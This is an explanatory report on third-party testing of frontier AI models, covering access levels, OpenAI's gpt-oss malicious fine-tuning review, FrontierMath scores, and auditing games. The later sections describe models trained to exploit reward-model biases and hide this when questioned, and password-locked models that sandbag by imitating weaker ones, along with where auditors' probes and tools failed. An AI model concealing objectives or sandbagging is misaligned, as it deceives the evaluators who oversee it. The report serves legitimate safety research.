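# Third-party access for evaluating AI models: developer-run tests, structured access and interactive testing

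## What outside testers can be given, and who runs the test

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is an assessment of its abilities, behaviour or safeguards by an organisation that did not build it. The practice developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a fairly small group of organisations does most of it. METR measures how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular tests models' hacking skills. Governments have also set up their own bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

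*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from a London defence institute, lists what outside testers look for. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Others measure the model's propensity to deceive, flatter or sabotage without being asked. Testers also attack the model's safeguards and study how much it would help someone who means harm.

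Developers run these tests themselves, with more staff and better knowledge of the model. The case for outside testers is that they can catch problems a developer is badly placed to notice or admit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to groupthink in close teams and to a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough also bears the cost of any delay. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early. The paper also cites safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release and the developers then fixed.

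Anyone can test an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders use it through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send queries and receive answers. Before release, they need the developer's permission to use it at all. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant that permission through individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warns in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that testers who proceed without permission may face legal claims over copyright, contract and terms of service.

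This kind of dependence affects what people study. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that some had dropped whole lines of work, such as the study of behaviour that only the largest models show, because they could not get access to a suitable model. Even when a model is publicly released, its refusals and filters can block a test. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* and its comments describe how uneven access was in mid-2026. In late June, the public could not buy access to the strongest internal models. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its guardrails off, while a commenter reported that Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without its filters on AI-research questions.

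### How deeply the tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scale of access from software security. With black-box access, the tester can only write inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internal signals. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and change everything inside the model.

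For example, a tester might want to know whether a model deceives its user. She could set it up as a used-car sales assistant, tell it in its instructions that one car has a cracked engine block, and then ask, posing as a customer, whether that car's engine is sound.

With black-box access she can hold that conversation several hundred times, in varied wording, and count the false answers. A high count is a finding. A count of zero shows only that her wordings did not produce a lie, and a single false answer leaves open whether the model lied or lost track of a detail. Three extras would help her, and none of them requires a look inside the model:

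- **The chain of thought**, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. Developers often hide or summarise it for ordinary users. If it mentions the crack and then plans around the customer's question, the false answer looks much more like a lie. It is still imperfect evidence: Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions did not match how they had reached them.
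- **A helpful-only model**, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An assistant that declines to discuss the engine tells her nothing about whether it could mislead a customer well.
- **Checkpoints**, saved versions from different points in training. The same questions, put to a series of them, would show when the false answers began.

All three help with elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers can also use better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. When elicitation is poor, the test misses abilities the model has.

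Grey-box access would give her the model's probabilities. A language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose she restricts the assistant to a one-word reply, asks a hundred times, and gets "cracked" every time. The probabilities might still show a one-in-a-thousand chance of "sound", which would mean about a thousand false answers across a million customers. A hundred samples would probably not include any of them.

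White-box access lets a tester see the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, and the gradients, which show how a small change in one number would alter the result. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user's views. If no classifier can tell from the internal states whether the user sounded conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against political pandering than any number of sample chats. In the car test, the tester could similarly train a classifier on the activations at the moment of the answer, to separate conversations in which the instructions mentioned the crack from those in which they did not. If the classifier succeeds, the information was still present when the model gave the false answer. If it fails, the model may have lost the information, but a weak classifier would fail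 too, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. Gradients would also let the tester search automatically for wordings that bring out the lie, including strings of gibberish that no human would think to try.

Not everyone accepts that auditors need any of this. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising algorithm auditor's reply to the paper, argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is the engineers' job. On this view, an auditor need not care about a system's underlying reasoning so long as it consistently passes a good set of tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that sampling a model's answers, often after some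 fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), was enough for many evaluations at the time, although their interviewees doubted that this would last.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of system in mind. mathbabe works from historical data on how an algorithm treated real people, which can show whether one group fared worse than another. An unreleased model has no such history, and the behaviour that worries its testers may be rare or may not have occurred yet. Testers can prove that a failure exists with a finite number of queries, but they can't rule out failures without further assumptions. For a car assistant already in use, a file of past sales conversations might well be enough. The argument for deeper access is stronger for a new model, and an experiment on a model with a deliberately hidden objective has since tested that argument directly.

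### Access, information and time

Depth of access is only part of what a developer can give outside testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often group together as "access".

Model access ranges from no contact before release to white-box access, as described above. Model information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. A developer can disclose each of these in more or less detail. For internal tests, the least detailed disclosure is an attestation, a formal statement by the developer. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A more detailed disclosure describes the methods and gives confidence intervals, and the most detailed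 includes complete reports and transcripts.

The third thing testers can be given is time. Charnock and colleagues take 20 business days as the norm, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can mostly run tools they already have and catch obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design a test for the specific model, fix it when it breaks and run it again. Longer testing periods take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change in the meantime, so that the version on sale differs from the one tested.

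One kind of access can partly make up for another. For example, token probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples, which helps a tester with little time. Extensive documentation, however, is little use to a tester who has only a week, and a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches a model's behaviour) is very hard to find through queries, even with the full training data.

From these parts Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

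| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, token probabilities, control over sampling | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sensitive topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Methods behind the internal tests, configuration of tools | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts |
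| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

Charnock and colleagues judge that developers can provide AL2 today. AL3 is more experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Such access carries risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of it. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with technical controls, contracts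 and practices from other industries.

The levels are a useful shorthand, but they have some flaws. Charnock and colleagues write that AL1 leaves too little time to design or repeat tests, yet they assign it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. They worked from public records, so private practice may differ. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but move the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2, and Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought as grey-box. If a report states only "AL1" or "black-box", readers therefore can't tell whether the tester could read the model's reasoning, which could be the most telling evidence in the car test.

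### Who runs the test

The three levels don't determine who carries out the test. In mediated testing, the developer, or a system that both sides have agreed on, carries out or filters the tester's requests. In interactive testing, the tester queries or examines the model directly and chooses each step based on the last result. Many arrangements fall between the two, because a developer can restrict the tester's live access.

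Most such channels are based on structured access, which Shevlane (2022) proposed in *Structured Access* as a middle way between publishing a model and withholding it. He treats a model as both information (a file that people can copy) and a tool that people can use. Once a developer gives away the file, it can't take it back or limit its use, and releasing only part of the information doesn't restrict people to harmless uses. A developer that instead provides access to the tool has more control, because it can allow only certain uses, set rules for each user, watch for breaches and withdraw permission later. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. Shevlane answered the objection that this concentrates power in developers' hands by suggesting that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum of access for outside researchers.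 He added that giving everyone a copy lets people use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it.

Shevlane wrote about structured access for users in general. Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to research and called for "research APIs", which would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models and versions that stay available after newer ones appear.

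How directly a tester acts and how deeply she sees are independent of each other. The car test could take any of these forms:

| Who runs the test | With black-box depth | With white-box depth |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Staff put the tester's questions to the model and send back the answers | Staff run the tester's classifier on the activations and send back its accuracy |
| The tester, through a controlled interface | She questions the assistant live and follows up on odd replies | She builds and refines the classifier remotely, while the weights stay on the developer's servers |
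| Sealed hardware | Her secret questions go in and an agreed score comes out | Her secret classifier goes in and an agreed score comes out |
| The tester, on the developer's premises | She questions an unreleased version at a company desk | She reads the activations, alters them and looks again |

A developer-run evaluation can examine a model in great depth without giving the outsider direct access to it. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could upload a tool for analysing a model's internals, which the developer would run before returning the results. But the tester cannot follow up on those results directly. If the assistant changed the subject in seven conversations out of three hundred, she has to request another round of testing to ask it about them. She also has to trust that the staff used the right version and elicited its behaviour properly. Running the test this way shows the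 developer her questions, and Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know a test can adjust the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw. In one half-way arrangement they describe, the outsider gets full access to a mock version of the model and data, and uses it to write and debug the test before the developer runs it on the real one. This catches faulty code early, but the tester still learns of anything surprising about the real model only from the results.

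With an ordinary API, by contrast, the tester can follow up on the seven odd conversations immediately but sees only text. A richer interface could offer what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any analysis on the model's internals but not copy its parameters. They consider designing such an interface an unsolved problem, because some requests that look harmless individually would together let a user rebuild the model. They also suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

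A developer and a tester who do not trust each other can use a secure enclave, which is sealed hardware that runs agreed code on secret data without revealing either party's secrets to the other or to the machine's operator. The developer never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the tester never sees the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues report a trial by Anthropic and the UK institute using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves remain awkward to run because all parties have to be online at the same time. Enclaves also suit questions that the tester can decide on in advance. If the agreed output is a single score, the tester cannot see whether any of the conversations behind it were unusual.

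Working on the developer's premises brings outside testers closest to what the company's own researchers can do, especially when they are embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as staff. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit facilities in person. They expect on-site work to be more flexible than an API and less likely to leak the model, but to require travel and confidentiality agreements like those that bind employees. They are less sure that a company could enforce such agreements as firmly on visitors as on its own staff without legal backing.

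## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: run by the developer, reviewed by outsiders

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests, so tests of the released version reveal little about what a determined attacker could turn it into. OpenAI tried to find out by building dangerous versions itself. It then asked outside experts for a methodology review, in which reviewers assess how a developer designed and ran its tests without running the tests themselves.

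### What OpenAI tested

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's procedure, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They worked on the larger gpt-oss model and assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

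The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Further training aimed to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the team trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw in a practice system to find a hidden string.

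OpenAI measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but OpenAI left that out because the model was not close to High and it doubted that a little more training would change this.

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version scored below o3 too, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Among the open-weight models compared, gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by a small margin. OpenAI's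 internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field, and the company released the models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Their comparison with rival open models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because they did not fine-tune the rivals.

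### What the reviewers saw and asked for

The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to the model card OpenAI released with gpt-oss, they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the authors. METR (2025) adds that the transcripts it initially received came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had already tried the method. METR therefore judged the procedure largely from that earlier trial.

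OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release it.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent.

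| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the test of laboratory troubleshooting, called ProtocolQA | Fixed problems that had inflated scores, re-ran the models and added a new test based on unpublished procedures |
| Train the model on material closer to that test | Added exercises containing deliberate mistakes |
| Separate refusals from real inability | Reported refusals before and after the training |
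| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing power | Added these to the paper |
| Explain what would make a model High | Described a holistic judgement, without publishing the thresholds |
| Let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test | Declined, because partial trials suggested little gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds | Declined, because no other test gave the same signal |
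| Recalculate closed models' scores, counting refusals as zero | Declined, because closed models rarely refused on most of these tests |

The work on ProtocolQA is the best evidence that the review was useful. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so METR thought a model's classification might depend heavily on this one. The faulty version overestimated performance and so made models look more dangerous, but an error in the other direction could have hidden a real risk.

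METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and lists 8 as implemented, while OpenAI lists 9. The difference may come from the request for clear risk criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR calls only partially addressed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI applied a standard it had set in advance.

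METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared in October 2025, more than two months after the release. METR says its conclusions did not change during OpenAI's review, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The removed passage concerned OpenAI's response on the risk criteria, an issue on which METR remained dissatisfied.

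The review could not establish that OpenAI had run the final experiments correctly. METR checked most of the follow-up against the published paper, which could show that OpenAI had added a dataset or a graph but not that the code behind it worked. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

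### Why OpenAI chose a review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company ran the tests itself and had outsiders review its methods. Malicious fine-tuning on this scale takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. OpenAI thought independent tests would probably not have revealed the worst case, and that outsiders' time was better used checking its methods than repeating similar work. It hopes to use methodology review elsewhere when outsiders cannot practically run a test, or when no outside test exists yet.

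OpenAI used its own best reinforcement-learning system, which is a good argument for letting the developer do the training. An outsider with a weaker system would have produced a weaker attacker, and a reassuring result from a weak attack is little evidence that the model is safe.

The argument is weaker for the tests that follow training. Once OpenAI had built a fine-tuned model, an outsider could examine it without paying for another training run, and SecureBio did so. Wallace and colleagues report that the model performed about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's automated tests. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer tasks and experts probing the model by hand, it remained below o3 in reliability and depth, according to the model card. OpenAI reports no comparable outside test of the cybersecurity version. It could have offered one for much less than the training cost,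 although the tester would have needed secure access to a deliberately dangerous model.

Anyone with enough money can now try to check the results by doing similar training on the published weights, but it is too late to affect the release. OpenAI also kept its fine-tuned versions private and published only a general account of the method, to avoid helping attackers.

OpenAI also gives some organisations early versions of a model to test by their own methods, as it has with METR, and asks subject experts to try realistic tasks and score the model's help. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Its published contract excerpts require assessors to submit their work for written approval and to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Methodology review has also spread beyond OpenAI, and by November 2026 METR had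 published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Confirming a developer's work or testing independently

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Some confirm a developer's work. Others, which it calls "robustness" assessments, use independent methods to show whether a safety conclusion still holds. The third kind, supplementation, adds outside expertise or staff to the developer's own testing.

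| Purpose | Type | What the outsider does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication | Re-runs the developer's tests | Needs a nearly identical model and full documentation |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the right thing | Misses coding errors and faults that appear only when a test runs |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Checks the reasoning from the results to the safety claim | Relies on documents, which may not match the system in use |
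| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Applies methods of its own choice | Takes time, and quality varies |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Depends on the tester's skill |
| Supplementation | Specialist help | Designs or runs tests for the developer | Is not mainly a check on the developer's claims |

METR's work on gpt-oss was a methodology review, a term METR takes from the Forum. SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned model were closer to a robustness assessment. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models near one may benefit from both kinds of assessment. In biology, gpt-oss belonged in the second group, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its products, as High. METR's review and SecureBio's tests together therefore fit the Forum's advice for biology.

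The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and it presents outside work as something they may commission where they think it appropriate. Its categories are still useful because the phrase "externally assessed" can describe any row of the table, and a reviewer's approval of a test's design does not confirm its result.

### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

An outsider who repeats a developer's test can get a very different score even if neither side has made a mistake. This happened in 2025 with FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished math problems created by the research institute Epoch AI.

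In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch had reported scores below 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising and whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

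Epoch also said, in a statement under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he told readers, according to The Decoder, that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the problems it was holding back.

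On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for the released o3, which was about 10%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported. At least three things had changed since December:

- The model was different. OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, that the o3 on sale was not the preview version from December.
- The computing power was probably different. OpenAI also told the foundation that the released model could not use as much computation per question as the preview. Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used more computation on FrontierMath too, or a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts.
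- The problems were different. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI's score may have come from a version with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

Epoch had not taken part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only list possible explanations. Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. He did not know what settings had produced the higher score, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance.

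Results on the foundation's own puzzles suggest how much scores can depend on which version of a model is tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more, while the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. Computation was not the only difference here either, since OpenAI said the preview's training had included three quarters of the public puzzle dataset.

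The gap on FrontierMath is therefore not evidence that OpenAI misreported its score or trained on the problems. A better test for training on the problems would be to compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems that Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made that comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems open to OpenAI and 42% of those held back. On the hardest set, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results show no sign of an unfair advantage, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest one, and the results do not settle what happened with o3.

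The benchmark also contained errors that could not be detected from either score. Epoch AI had estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026, after an audit, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 then led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest set. The audit involved checking the questions and answers, which an outsider could do without special access to a model.

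Scores that developers publish can also change quickly. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found that a score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99%. OpenAI said that such adjustments between draft and final version were normal, and the foundation had independently measured 99.9%. The date, model version and settings matter as much as who ran the test when readers compare two scores.

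### What a clean batch of prompts can prove

If a developer runs an outsider's 1,000 prompts through a model and finds no harmful answer, the model could still give one, but the result limits how often that can happen on prompts of the same kind.

Let p be the true share of such prompts that produce a harmful answer. Each prompt then has a 1 − p chance of passing, and if the prompts are independent, all 1,000 pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability is about 5% if p is 0.3%, and lower if p is higher. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.3%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by n after n trials without a failure.

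A limit of 0.3% would allow up to 3,000 harmful answers across a million similar conversations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need to test about three million prompts without getting a harmful answer.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the ones that matter. If the tester wrote all 1,000 in plain English, the result gives no limit for prompts in Welsh, in code or in the middle of a long conversation. It also gives no limit for an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random and will keep trying until something works.

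An adaptive search, in which the tester uses each answer to choose the next prompt, is closer to what the attacker does. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when a prompt combines three unusual features, each appearing independently in one prompt out of 50. The full combination appears once in 125,000 prompts, so a random batch of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of including it. But if each feature on its own makes the answer slightly odd, a tester who notices the first oddity can keep that feature while looking for the second, and then keep both while looking for the third. On average, this takes about 50 prompts per feature, or 150 in all.

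The tester gains this advantage only if she can see the partial signs. If the developer returns only "pass" or "fail", every prompt before the last gets the same result, and she can't tell which ones to follow up. Full answers would help her, and the chain of thought might help more.

But an adaptive search cannot replace the batch, which estimates how often a known kind of prompt goes wrong. The tester chose her prompts to cause trouble, so the share that succeed does not show how often ordinary users will meet the problem. If she finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, and the result depends on her skill and the time she had. She is looking for a way to make the model fail, and her search gives some idea of how hard one is to find.

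OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to search for the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, then tested the versions it found on fixed sets of questions. METR could suggest directions for the search, but OpenAI's staff chose each step and saw the results first.

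## The hidden-objective experiment: one model audited with different access

To compare auditing methods, researchers need a model with a known fault, because otherwise they can't tell whether an auditor who found nothing missed something. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the experiment in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers call this kind of exercise an auditing game, and several groups have since run their own.

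### How Anthropic hid the objective

The hidden aim was to exploit reward models. Many developers train a chatbot with a reward model, a second system that scores its answers in place of human raters, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot may learn to give answers that fit the bias even when they serve the user worse. Anthropic's model did this systematically and concealed that it was doing so.

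Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, and describe the training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on synthetic documents about some fifty biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to act on all but five of these biases, which they left out as a check. The model exploited those five as well, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

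Finally, they trained the model to resist questioning. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training, so concealment also served the hidden objective. In one test, a user asked the rebuilt model why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds. Before the last stage of training, it attributed this to biases in its reward model, but afterwards it answered only that it found the format helpful.

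### What four teams can show

Three teams in Anthropic's game had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. Auditors also differ in skill, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

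The design also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because each team had both or neither. This matters because the training data included documents describing the biases that the model exploited. A team that noticed an odd film recommendation could search the data for films and might find a document explaining it. Auditors of a commercial model could not expect its training data to explain its faults so directly.

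Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives some idea of what each kind of access contributed. Anthropic replayed the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help people make sense of a model's internal activity. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic concluded that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. But the result may not carry over to human auditors, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, and they sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not.

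Researchers got the original model to reveal information about its biases in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that both methods failed almost completely on the Llama version. They then tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to label. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, urged the user to vote or added a needless decimal, which suggested a common cause. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run an auditing game with the Llama version, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor find the hidden objective.

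### The UK institute's game on deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, could lead an evaluator to declare a dangerous model safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had the models' weights from the start and were later allowed to train the models.

One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were honest. Some models also had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and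 could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate that it was sandbagging, before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small standard model with idle layers added | 95% | 95% |

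The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural, and the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes had pointed to Cedar, but the auditors gave them little weight because they were not sure what the probes were measuring and had seen them react to Baobab's double negatives.

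The best method in the second phase was to train a model on one correct worked example from a test and see whether its score on that test jumped. A large jump suggests that the model had the ability all along. This method exposed Cedar, but the auditors did not have time to try it on hacking tasks, and training Oak on other tasks did not change its hacking score. They therefore cleared Oak, which they had correctly suspected before they had the extra access. A later check showed that one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

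Honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a science test, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly as a way to bring out hidden ability. That may be enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator mostly needs to know what the model can do.

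With one team of auditors and five models, the game can't give reliable success rates. The scoring rules probably also encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their confidence. The sandbaggers had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so their chain of thought contained no plan to do so. In an easier practice game, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and wrongly flagged none of the honest models.

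### Comparisons of auditing tools

AuditBench tests tools on a larger scale. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. When it had only ordinary chat, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs.

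The three best tools were black-box. One wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it, a technique called prefilling. Another had the model write the user's turn, and the third had it continue plain text outside any conversation. The tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second AI system generated a wide range of prompts for them, but they were no better than chat when the agent had to write its own prompts.

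White-box tools gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four points. With one tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3% overall. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong problems.

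Two of the planted behaviours show how the tools helped:

- **Scepticism about AI regulation.** In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. Another tool that reads activations raised this to 14, and the best black-box tools reached 15.
- **Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.** No white-box tool helped. When the model had to write the user's turn, however, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how it treated people from other companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

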